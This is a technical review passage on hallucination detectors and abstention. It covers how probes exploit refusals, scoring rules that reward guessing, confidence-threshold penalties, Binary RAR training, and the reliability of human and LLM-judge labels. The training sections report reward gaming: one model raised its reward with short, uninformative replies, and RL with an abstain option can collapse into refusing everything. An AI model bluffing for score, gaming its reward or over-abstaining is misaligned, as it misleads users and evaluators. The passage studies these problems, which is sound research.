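On PopQA, removing Llama's refusals reduced the probe's lead over the best baseline from 24.9 to 20.8 points. The probe was still right 82.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the baseline, so it was not merely predicting refusals. Llama's activations also predicted refusals well, so a probe trained on the original labels could have used either the refusal signal or the correctness signal. Qwen refused so rarely that removing its refusals changed little, and there were too few to show reliably whether its activations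 predict refusals.

Kazei's estimate that about 83% of Llama's margin comes from telling correct answers from wrong ones is less certain than it looks, because the two margins behind it come from different graders. The 24.9-point margin, which includes refusals, comes from searching responses for the reference answer, and the 20.8-point margin, which excludes them, comes from an LLM judge. When Kazei changed only the labels in a separate run on TriviaQA, the judge's labels raised Llama's margin from 17.5 to 23.8 points, a bigger change than either fall in the table. Dropping refusals could therefore lower the margin by more than 4 points. The margins also varied between the 30 samples, from 20.6 to 29.0 with refusals and from 14.7 to 27.9 without them.

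In ConfabQA, a probe separated Qwen's refusals from its wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.944, apparently by anticipating a stock opening. Almost all of the refusals began with words such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the direction the probe found in the activations corresponded to variants of the word "as". Kazei then altered the activations to push 30 wrong answers towards refusal. At the stronger settings, nearly all of them began like refusals, but only 30% ended as refusals, and most of the others went on to give an answer.

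Pushing 30 refusals the other way worked much like a forced-answer test. At the strongest setting, 77% became wrong answers and 17% remained refusals, so at most two of the 30 became correct. This suggests that most of these abstentions were warranted. That is unsurprising, because all of Qwen's refusals were on questions classed as being about events after its knowledge cutoff.

Some of the refusals also contained false claims. When asked who was Treasury Secretary in January 2025, Qwen replied that there was none, and the judge labelled this a refusal. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which graded the same responses with web search, labelled 38 of the judge's 147 refusals as wrong answers. If Gemini's labels are correct, treating every refusal as not hallucinated would mislabel about a quarter of them.

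The study covers only models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and its single author relied on language models to write the questions and much of the code. Qwen3-1.7B judged all the responses, including those of the larger Llama model. Its labels agreed fairly well with Gemini's on Qwen's answers (kappa 0.78), but no person checked them. An automated audit of 400 unverified reference answers flagged 22 as wrong or based on a false premise, and another 43 as ambiguous. The results are good evidence that refusals can contribute to a probe's score, but how much they contribute needs testing on larger models with human labels.

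### What dropping abstentions leaves out

If a model abstains more often, dropping its abstentions leaves fewer questions, and the remaining questions are not a random sample. Qwen and Llama had almost the same accuracy on ConfabQA, but Llama refused far more often. The table is derived from Kazei's counts and percentages, and some of the Llama figures are approximate.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
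|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 235 | 240 |
| Wrong answers | 402 | 44 |
| Refusals | 147 | 500 |
| Responses left without refusals | 637 | 284 |
| Share of these about later events | 54% | 5% |
| Base rate, refusals labelled hallucinated | 70% | 69% |
| Base rate, refusals dropped | 63% | 15% |
| Base rate, refusals labelled not hallucinated | 51% | 6% |

If refusals were removed, more than half of Qwen's test would concern later events, but only 13 of Llama's responses would. A detector might then score better on one model than on the other because of the questions, not the models. Comparing only questions that both models answered would help, but would leave at most 284 of the 784 questions.

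Excluding abstentions can also make a detector look worse when the model starts to abstain more. Suppose a model gives 500 correct answers and 500 wrong ones, and 200 of the wrong answers are guesses. A detector ranks the guesses above correct answers 95% of the time and the other 300 errors above correct answers 75% of the time, so its AUROC is (300 × 0.75 + 200 × 0.95) / 500 = 0.83. If the model learns to abstain on the 200 questions where it guessed and the researcher drops them, AUROC falls to 0.75. The detector ranks the remaining answers exactly as before, but the errors that were easiest to detect are no longer in the data.

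In use, the detector will still have to score abstentions unless something removes them first. Suppose detector A flags 150 of the 300 wrong answers, 50 of the 500 correct ones and 195 of the 200 abstentions. Its precision is 75% (150 of 200 flags) in a test without abstentions, but would be 38% (150 of 395) in use if abstentions shouldn't be flagged. If the training data also contained no abstentions, the detector has had no chance to learn how to score them.

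A separate classifier could catch abstentions before they reach the detector, but it will miss some. If it misses a quarter, as the larger judges did in the tests for AbstentionBench, 50 of the 200 abstentions will still reach the detector. Researchers who drop abstentions should therefore report how many they dropped for each model and test the whole system with abstentions included.

### Choosing a convention for each use

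The right label depends on what will happen when the detector raises an alarm.

| Use | Label for an abstention with no false claim | Pairwise values that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Warning a reader about false statements | 0 | Wrong above correct; wrong above abstention |
| Predicting, before generation, that the model will need help | 1 | Wrong above correct; abstention above correct |
| Predicting, before generation, that the model will make a false statement | 0 | Wrong above correct; wrong above abstention |
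| Choosing among sampled answers | Between a correct and a wrong answer | All three |

A reader can already see that "I don't know" is not an answer, so a hallucination warning would add nothing and could make other warnings less credible. This is true even if the model could have answered. Dropping abstentions from the data is also reasonable if a reliable classifier removes them before the detector runs.

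*Prompt Embedding Probes* distinguishes detection before the model generates an answer from detection afterwards.

The linear probe that *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses as a baseline can run before or after generation, depending on which token's activations it receives. Before generation there is no response to inspect, so a system cannot filter out abstentions and the detector has to predict them too. Abstentions should be labelled 1 if an alarm sends the question to a stronger model or a search engine, because an abstention is then a failure, and 0 if an alarm only blocks false statements. A probe with three classes, such as correct, wrong and abstention, could serve both purposes.

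When a system chooses among sampled answers, a correct answer is usually best and an abstention is better than a wrong answer. A two-value label cannot express this order. Suresh and colleagues give wrong answers and abstentions the same label, so the detector learns to rank correct answers above both, but not to rank abstentions above wrong answers. If abstentions are instead labelled 0, the same label as correct answers, the detector might rank "I don't know" above a correct answer. Training on three ordered classes, or using one detector for false claims and another for abstentions, would avoid both problems.

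Suresh and colleagues also measured the effect of trying again before abstaining, using three older models with 7 billion parameters on TriviaQA and StrategyQA. When the system abstained whenever the detector flagged the first response, it abstained on 51.5% of questions on average, and 67.6% of the answers it gave were not hallucinated. When it first tried an alternative response, it abstained on 27.0%, and 65.7% of its answers were not hallucinated.

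The second method answers many more questions than the first, with almost the same accuracy on the questions it answers. As a share of all questions, non-hallucinated answers rose from about 33% to 48%, and hallucinated answers rose from about 15% to 25%. Whether the second method is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

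## Scoring abstentions when evaluating or training a model

Researchers can also use the grades "correct", "wrong" and "abstention" to score the answering model itself. They must then decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and each common measure implies a different decision.

### Six measures from the same counts

The model in the earlier example answers 500 questions correctly and 300 incorrectly, and abstains on 200. A second model knows just as much but guesses on those 200 questions and gets 20 of them right. In the table, *c*, *w* and *a* are the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and *N* is their total.

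| Measure | Formula | Abstaining model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / *N* | 50% | 52% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | *c* / (*c* + *w*) | 62.5% | 52% |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 2*c* / (*N* + *c* + *w*) | 0.556 | 0.520 |
| Errors over all questions | *w* / *N* | 30% | 48% |
| Errors over attempted questions | *w* / (*c* + *w*) | 37.5% | 48% |
| Errors over non-correct responses | *w* / (*w* + *a*) | 60% | 100% |

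The guessing model does better only on accuracy. It scores two percentage points higher but gives 180 more wrong answers.

SimpleQA's F-score, the harmonic mean of the first two measures, discourages guessing only mildly. The formula implies that one more guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For the abstaining model that threshold is 28%, so guesses with a 10% chance of being right lower its expected score. A weak model with an F-score of 0.1 would gain from any guess with more than a 5% chance, so the F-score encourages guessing most in the lowest-scoring models.

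The last measure shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Any model that makes an error and never abstains scores 100%, even if it is 99% accurate. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If the abstaining model learned the answers to 100 of the questions it had declined, its rate would go from 60% to 75% even though it made no new errors.

### Hallucination rates with different denominators

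Papers and leaderboards use the name "hallucination rate" for more than one of these measures. The website Live in the Future lists an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis. These figures are consistent if the rate is the share of non-correct responses that are errors, which would mean GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 6%. The 86% can't be a share of all questions, because the two figures add up to 143%, or a share of attempted questions, because accuracy could then be at most 14%.

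Live in the Future divides 86 by 57 and concludes that the model gives about 1.51 confident wrong answers for every correct one. If it had expressed both numbers as shares of all questions, the ratio would have been about 0.65.

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between models. In Wei and colleagues' SimpleQA results, Claude 3 Haiku made more errors per attempted question than GPT-4o. But errors made up 21% of Haiku's non-correct responses (errors plus abstentions), compared with 98% of GPT-4o's.

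Even one paper may define the hallucination rate in two ways. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) report errors as a share of all questions for short answers, but wrong claims as a share of all claims for long ones. The averaging method also affects the rate. Before their training, one model's biographies averaged 30.0 claims, of which 8.8 were correct, so 71% of the claims were wrong. For the same test, they report a hallucination rate of 76.2%. The gap may arise because averaging each biography's own rate gives short, poor biographies more weight than pooling all the claims does.

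A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. With those three counts, readers can calculate every measure in the table.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading helps hallucinations persist. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including an abstention. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. The paper compares models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank earns nothing.

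Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still score an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues think that adding more hallucination tests would not help much, because models that bluff would still score better on all the other benchmarks. They want to change how established benchmarks are scored instead, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix faults in software.

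The mathematical part of this argument is hard to dispute, but it only shows which strategy earns the highest score. A review of scoring rules can't show whether leaderboards caused current models to guess. The paper also reprints a result showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. This is consistent with the argument, although reinforcement learning changes many things at once.

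### Deriving a penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to take points away for wrong answers and to state the rule in the prompt. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. The expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)λ.

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when *p*/(1 − *p*) > λ. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the penalty should therefore be

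λ = *t* / (1 − *t*).

A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 gives 3 points and 0.9 gives 9. (The paper mistakenly prints 2 for 0.75.) A threshold of 0 gives no penalty, which is ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

| Points per question | Abstaining model | Guessing model | Model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 0, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0 |
| *t* = 0.5, penalty 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
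| *t* = 0.75, penalty 3 | −0.40 | −0.92 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the guessing model loses almost all its points. At 0.75, both models would do better to say nothing. The average score equals

share of questions attempted × (accuracy on attempted questions − *t*) / (1 − *t*),

so it is negative whenever accuracy on attempted questions is below the threshold. The abstaining model is right on 62.5% of its attempts, which is enough for a threshold of 0.5 but not for 0.75. This doesn't make every one of its answers a bad bet. It may have been nearly certain of several hundred of them and lost its points on the rest.

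These scores also apply a penalty that neither model was told about. A model told that the threshold was 0.75 could have abstained more often, which is why the proposal puts the rule in the prompt.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a later version of the rule, from a 2026 journal article by Kalai and colleagues. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0, and an abstention *t*. This is the same rule on a different scale, since answering still has a higher expected score than abstaining only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, the abstaining model would score 0.65, the guessing model 0.52, and a model that always abstains 0.75. The later version may be easier to accept because no score is negative, but it makes the gaps between models look smaller at high thresholds.

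### Objections to the penalty

No single confidence threshold suits every use, and the designers of a general benchmark can't know which users' needs it should reflect. Kalai and colleagues agree that matching the penalty to real harm is impractical, but argue that an arbitrary threshold is still fair if the prompt states it, because the model can adapt. One model could then be the best at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, models that answer more readily score best at low thresholds and cautious ones at high thresholds, so the ranking depends on an undisclosed choice of threshold.

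Grading with three outcomes is also crude. It penalizes a trivial error as much as a dangerous one, and it ignores hedges, omitted details and questions the model asks the user. The paper acknowledges this and defends the scheme only as an improvement on grading with two outcomes. It suggests that degrees of hallucination would be more natural for long answers, but doesn't work out how to score them.

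In practice, a model may also fail to follow the stated rule. Its score would then depend on both how well it follows instructions and how well it judges its own knowledge. Developers might still want to measure the two together, but they could not attribute a low score to the model's poor judgment of what it knows.

### Whether open models follow a stated threshold

Moon tested this on 12 checkpoints, three training stages from each of four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 short questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. The prompt told them to abstain if their probability of being correct was below the threshold, and gave the score for abstaining. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 scored worse than a model that always abstains.

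On half of the questions, Moon also tried adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average abstention rate across the 12 checkpoints.

| Prompt | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line changed abstention far more than the threshold, which had almost no effect. A model that followed the rule should abstain more as the threshold rises, but without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 percentage points between 0.5 and 0.9. With the line, the checkpoints already abstained on 93% of questions at 0.5, so there was little room for an increase. Four other models had more room, abstaining on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, but their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

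Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at a higher one, unless the prompt has changed its estimate of how likely it is to be right. Across five thresholds, decisions broke this pattern on 1.4% to 40.1% of the questions, depending on the checkpoint.

These models may have poorly estimated their own chances of being correct, so Moon showed each checkpoint its own answer with the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better, at 0.46 and 0.31, but their abstention rates on real questions still changed by only about three points.

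The alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, used graded examples to convert the probability of "true" into an estimated chance that the answer was right, and withheld answers below the threshold. With this method, raising the threshold never leads to more answers. At a threshold of 0.5, it answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy, whereas models prompted with the extra line answered 7%. However, the method depends on suitable graded examples. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, it did worse than always abstaining.

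This evidence comes from one researcher and covers short questions, models of up to 32 billion parameters and mostly one wording of the threshold. Larger models may behave differently. According to Moon, the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 article did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they too scored below a model that always abstains. For now, an evaluation with a stated penalty should also report whether the model's decisions change with the penalty, because a high abstention rate could be a response to the wording alone.

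### When models abstain too much

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web post about the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain. This is true, but a model that answers "I don't know" to every question also never hallucinates, so any measure of errors needs to be paired with a measure of unnecessary abstention.

On one HalluLens task, for example, the model with the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted had a false-refusal rate of 56.77%, meaning it declined more than half the questions it should have answered. Ranking models only by their errors on attempted questions would put this model first.

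A false-refusal rate depends on which abstentions count as false and on the denominator. In the running example, the abstaining model declined 200 questions and would have answered 20 of them correctly if forced to guess. If every question has an answer and any abstention on such a question counts as false, the rate is 20% of all questions. If only those 20 abstentions count, the rate is 10% of abstentions, or about 4% of the 520 questions the model could have got right. The 20% figure requires no extra responses from the model, but it can't separate excessive caution from ignorance.

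It may be reasonable to mark an abstention as wrong if the model has already shown that it knows the relevant facts. This situation could arise in the test that Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) use in *Composition Collapse*. They score a combined question, such as whether the telephone or flight came first, only after checking that the model gives each date consistently when the question is rephrased and answers each part correctly on its own. Giving the model credit for abstaining on the combined question would hide the failure that the test is meant to find.

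Yet passing the checks on both facts did not guarantee a right answer. DeepHermes-3, a model trained to imitate another model's reasoning, passed both checks on 19 two-fact questions but got nine of them wrong, while Qwen3-8B made no errors on 17. These samples are tiny, but abstaining is somewhat reasonable for a model that is right only half the time on such questions. Whether an abstention deserves credit depends on the test's purpose. A test of ability should tell the model to make its best guess, and can then fairly count an abstention as wrong. A test of caution should allow abstentions and score them separately.

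### Rewarding abstention in training

Developers face the same choices when they train a model with reinforcement learning, which makes the model's higher-reward responses more likely. With an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, an abstention earns as little as an error. Chen and colleagues changed this with Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward), which they used to further train two finished models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B.

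The training prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and each was paired with relevant web pages. During training, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared each response with passages from these pages. The response earned 1 if it contradicted none of them and 0 otherwise. A correct short answer and "I don't know" therefore both earn 1. A weakness of checking only for contradictions is that a response can also earn 1 when it includes an invented detail that the passages never mention.

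The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on PopQA and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, when the prompt allowed it to abstain. Some values are calculated from the paper's other figures, and the last two rows apply the penalties derived above.

| | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
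| Abstained | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |
| Points per question, *t* = 0.5 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Points per question, *t* = 0.75 | −1.93 | −0.62 | −1.01 | −0.41 |

On PopQA, the share of wrong answers fell by 44.4 percentage points, or 62% of its starting value. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points, a loss of about an eighth of the model's correct answers. On GPQA, accuracy fell by 4.6 points. The model went from rarely abstaining to abstaining on most PopQA questions, which is the most direct evidence here that rewards affect how often models guess. The model still answers too often given the penalty, since fewer than half of its remaining PopQA answers are right.

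The model doesn't seem to have lost any knowledge in training. When the prompt required an answer, its accuracy was 20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA, slightly higher than before training. Assuming that its other answers stayed the same in both tests, most of its abstentions were well chosen. Requiring an answer added 2.6 points on PopQA, where the model had abstained on 55.2% of questions, so roughly one abstention in twenty gave up a correct answer. On GPQA it was about one in six, fewer than random guessing among four options should get right.

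In long answers, the model mostly left claims out. The average number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

### What stops the model from always abstaining

Binary RAR rewards an abstention as much as a correct answer, so a model never gains by answering, even when it is certain. On the scale where an abstention earns *t*, Binary RAR sets *t* to 1, whereas ordinary accuracy sets it to 0. A model that always abstained would get the full reward on every short question, but the rest of the training procedure prevents this.

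One safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original model, called a KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If π₀(*y*) is the original probability of response *y*, *r*(*y*) is its reward and β is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

Correct answers and abstentions have the same reward, so the formula multiplies both by the same factor and their ratio doesn't change. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, gets it wrong 38% of the time and abstains 2% of the time. If training removed all the errors, it would answer correctly about 97% of the time. If it instead started with 1% correct answers, 89% errors and 10% abstentions, it would abstain about 91% of the time. Real training can't adjust each question separately and stops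 long before reaching this ideal, which may be why the model lost some correct answers and kept many errors.

The algorithm also doesn't push the model to abstain on questions it always gets right. It generates several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average, so if all the responses earn 1, it reinforces none of them. It also can't reinforce abstention if the model never abstains, and Chen and colleagues note that their method relies on starting from a model that can already express uncertainty.

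The safeguards need tuning. In one comparison, the model raised its reward by giving very short, uninformative responses when the KL weight was 0.001, but not when it was 0.003. The researchers also stopped training if performance on any of their general tests fell by more than 10%.

### Rewards with three values

A reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for an error would encourage the model to answer when it is confident enough. In principle, the penalty λ derived earlier would set this confidence threshold directly, and training would no longer have to rely on the KL penalty to protect correct answers.

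Results so far are mixed. Moon cites two studies from 2025. In the first, Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty, and at high penalties these models did better than a threshold applied from outside. A single model that read the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it. In the second, Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt, but the trained model's decisions were insensitive to the threshold.

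Moon tried to teach OLMo 3 7B when to answer through supervised training on examples at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5, but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 0.3, which it had not seen in training. It answered 1% at 0.75, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that to at least 93%. A version trained on four thresholds behaved more consistently, but the same line still made it answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

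Three-valued rewards can also lead a model to abstain on every question, which Binary RAR avoided. Moon reports that Che and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning with abstention as an option can collapse in this way. This may happen because abstaining on everything can immediately improve the score and is much easier to learn than telling good answers from bad ones. With a penalty of 1, a model that is right on 35% of its answers loses 0.3 points per answer on average, while abstaining scores 0. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal, and an algorithm that compares responses within the group gets no signal to start answering again.

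## Measuring how reliable the labels are

A hallucination label can be wrong because the reference answer is faulty, because the people who set the standard disagree or make mistakes, or because an automatic grader departs from that standard. It helps to measure these errors separately, because more annotator votes won't correct a faulty reference answer and a better grader won't settle a dispute about what counts as a hallucination.

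### Errors in the reference answers

OpenAI based its estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty on a check in which a third person answered 1,000 of the questions. This person's answers differed from the reference answers on 5.6% of them. In half of these cases the third person or the grader had made a mistake, and in the other half (2.8% of the questions) the question itself had a problem. The 95% confidence interval for that 2.8% is about 1.9% to 4.0%. The true share could be higher, because the check can't reveal a wrong reference answer if all three people relied on the same mistaken website.

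*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) describes a cleaned version of SimpleQA that keeps 1,000 of its 4,326 questions. Most of the questions were removed for reasons unrelated to wrong answers. The largest step dropped 1,231 questions so that no two shared a source document, and later steps dropped more to remove near-duplicates, respect web publishers' choices and balance the topics. Only two steps dealt with conflicting sources, and they reduced the set by 12%, from 1,218 questions to 1,073.

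This is four times OpenAI's estimate, but a question's reference answer can be correct even when sources conflict. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 54.0% to 56.5% over these two steps, which implies a score of roughly 36% on the removed questions. Some of its answers marked wrong there were probably correct and contradicted a wrong reference answer, although the questions may also have been harder.

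Faulty references distort the labels most when the model is accurate. Suppose 30 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and every response to those 30 questions gets the label 1. A model that is right 40% of the time makes 600 real errors, and the faulty references add about 12 false labels, or 2% of its hallucination labels. A model that is right 95% of the time makes 50 real errors, and the faulty references add 28 or 29 false labels, which is more than a third of its hallucination labels.

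### How often people agree

Agreement figures depend on what the annotators had to label. Niu and colleagues had two people label each RAGTruth response and called in a third when the two differed considerably. In *INTRYGUE*, a paper on a detector for answers based on documents, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) had three people label 100 answers from CoQA.

| Dataset | Unit | Agreement between people |
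|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | response | 91.8% |
| RAGTruth | span | 78.8% |
| Valjakka and colleagues, all short answers | response | 90.3%, kappa 0.808 |
| Valjakka and colleagues, TruthfulQA only | response | 85.9%, kappa 0.690 |
| CoQA | response | 80.7%, average of three pairs |
| TRIVIA+ | sentence | kappa 0.46 where three people voted |

The two RAGTruth figures come from the same annotators, so the 13-point gap reflects the difference between labeling whole responses and marking exact words. A detector that has to find the exact hallucinated words is therefore tested against less reliable labels than one that scores whole responses. The kappa for TRIVIA+ is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two graders.

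TRIVIA+ was harder to annotate because its documents are long. After two rounds of training, the 18 annotators were individually correct about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were correct 89% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, two annotators who agreed on a yes-or-no label would be correct about 92% of the time. The observed 89% suggests that some cases misled both. A majority of three would be correct at most 87% of the time, which is the figure for independent mistakes.

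In the first round, Chen and colleagues therefore had two annotators label each sentence, increasing to four if the two disagreed and six if there was still no clear majority. For the remaining two-thirds of the data, they removed the least accurate annotators and collected three votes per sentence.

Each response then received the strictest label given to any of its sentences, which can magnify errors. If the final vote wrongly flags 5% of clean sentences, and the errors are independent, about 23% of clean five-sentence responses will be wrongly flagged.

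High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since two annotators can miss the same error. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth with a re-annotated version. The two differ in 1,546 cases, and in 676 of these the original annotators had marked no hallucination. In one, the source described an illness that affected 100 people (95 passengers and 5 crew), but the response gave "100 passengers and 5 crew".

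RAGTruth has 10,126 responses with no marked hallucination. If each case is one response and the new labels are right, at least 6.7% of the clean labels in the comparison were wrong. The new labels may also be stricter than the old ones.

### Raw agreement when hallucinations are rare

In RAGTruth's question-answering task, only 48 of GPT-4's 989 answers contain a hallucination. A grader that labelled every answer 0 would agree with the annotators 95.1% of the time, but it would find none of the hallucinations and its kappa would be 0.

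Graders of very different reliability can therefore have the same percentage agreement. Across all of RAGTruth, where 43.1% of responses are hallucinated, 91.8% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83 if both annotators flagged responses at that rate. On GPT-4's answers alone, the same agreement would correspond to a kappa of only 0.11, because chance agreement would already be 90.8%.

A related weakness of kappa is that it changes with the base rate even if the grader's accuracy does not. A grader that wrongly flags 10% of clean responses and misses 10% of hallucinated ones has a kappa of 0.80 with the true labels if half of the responses are hallucinated, but 0.43 if 5% are. The false-positive and false-negative rates describe the grader more directly, so researchers should report both alongside kappa.

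### Disagreement about the criterion

Some disagreements are slips, such as overlooking a number in a long document. Slips tend to be scattered, so collecting more votes on each item will correct most of them. Other disagreements arise because careful annotators apply different rules. These tend to concentrate on one type of case, with the same people on the same side each time, so a majority vote only shows which rule is more popular among the annotators.

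In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues counted two kinds of output as hallucinations that other researchers might not. Some models read an empty field in a business record as "no", so they stated that a business had no outdoor seating when the entry was just missing. Others added details that were not in the source but might have been true. Both kinds have special tags, so researchers with a different criterion can change the label.

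The instructions for TRIVIA+ settle similar cases in advance. In one example, an answer calls Pete Docter the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar, but the article mentions only "Docter". Annotators may look up general terms but not facts about particular people, so the right label is "not mentioned". Without this rule, one annotator might treat his job title as common knowledge and another as an unsupported claim.

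The re-annotation of RAGTruth added 3,540 spans, probably partly because the original annotators missed errors and partly because the criterion changed. Of the added spans, 39% are unsupported generalisations and 18% are inferences stated as fact. Whether a generalisation goes too far is often a matter of judgement. The 25% that involve numbers or logic are more likely to be errors the original annotators overlooked.

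In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), four language models flagged doubtful labels in several fact-checking datasets, and the researchers checked the models' reasoning by hand. They corrected the clear label errors in one new dataset and moved the ambiguous examples to another. This is better than forcing a label on every example, because a detector's score on ambiguous examples mostly depends on which reading the annotators chose.

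### One judge's errors in detail

Automatic graders can be compared with people in the same way. The counts below compare GPT-5-mini's grades with the annotator's labels for 300 answers from Llama-3-8B. Valjakka and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to grade the answers for faithfulness to the reference, while the annotator had labelled them for factual correctness.

| | Annotator: hallucinated | Annotator: not hallucinated | Total |
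|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: hallucinated | 131 | 70 | 201 |
| Judge: not hallucinated | 3 | 96 | 99 |
| Total | 134 | 166 | 300 |

The two agree on 131 + 96 = 227 answers, or 75.7%. The annotator flagged 44.7% of the answers and the judge 67.0%, so by chance they would both flag 0.447 × 0.670 = 29.9% and both accept 0.553 × 0.330 = 18.3%. Chance agreement is therefore 48.2%, and

κ = (0.757 − 0.482) / (1 − 0.482) = 0.53.

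The judge's errors were lopsided, which a kappa of 0.53 doesn't show. The judge wrongly flagged 42% of the correct answers (70 of 166), mostly because the prompt penalised true additions, but missed only 2% of the hallucinated ones (3 of 134). Its labels therefore gave a hallucination rate of 67.0% instead of 44.7%.

Conversely, the base rate can be nearly correct even when many labels are wrong. When the prompt asked for factual correctness, the judge made 15 false positives and 21 false negatives on the same answers. Its base rate was 42.7%, only two points too low, but 12% of its labels were wrong.

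A judge's errors can also be one-sided when it is meant to follow the same rules as the annotators. *LEMON* (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B as a judge to extend RAGTruth's labels to responses from three newer models. In a small manual check, the judge mostly erred by flagging too much and rarely missed a clear hallucination.

### What label errors do to AUROC

Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of 0.85 on these 300 answers, and a researcher estimates that AUROC using the labels from the judge's faithfulness prompt. AUROC compares each of the 201 answers labelled 1 with each of the 99 labelled 0, which gives 19,899 pairs. Because some labels are wrong, there are four kinds of pair.

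| Answer labelled 1 is really | Answer labelled 0 is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the answer labelled 1 scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| hallucinated | not hallucinated | 63.2% | 0.85 |
| not hallucinated | not hallucinated | 33.8% | 0.50 |
| hallucinated | hallucinated | 2.0% | 0.50 |
| not hallucinated | hallucinated | 1.1% | 0.15 |

The last column assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the detector's scores within each true class. In other words, the correct answers that the judge wrongly flagged score no higher or lower than other correct answers, and the hallucinated answers it missed are typical of hallucinated answers. The weighted average is then 0.72. In general,

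measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*a* − *b*) × (true AUROC − 0.5),

where *a* is the share of the answers labelled 1 that are really hallucinated (131/201 = 0.65) and *b* is the same share for the answers labelled 0 (3/99 = 0.03).

With these labels, even a perfect detector would score only 0.81. The labels from the factual prompt would still reduce 0.85 to 0.77. Under the assumption, every detector's score moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so a better detector still ranks above a worse one, apart from sampling error. But a true gap of 0.05 would shrink to 0.03, and confirming it would take about 2.6 times as many responses.

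The assumption often fails because the judge and the detector respond to the same features. Judges disagree with people more often on long answers, and many detectors give long answers higher scores. The judge may therefore wrongly flag the same correct answers that the detector scores too high.

The detector's true AUROC would still be 0.85 if it ranked hallucinated answers above the 70 wrongly flagged ones in only 70% of pairs, and above the other 96 correct answers in 96%. If it also ranked the wrongly flagged answers above the other correct ones in 89% of pairs, and the three missed hallucinations were typical, its measured AUROC would be 0.92. The same number of label errors can therefore make a detector look much worse or better than it is.

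### Errors that the judge and the detector share

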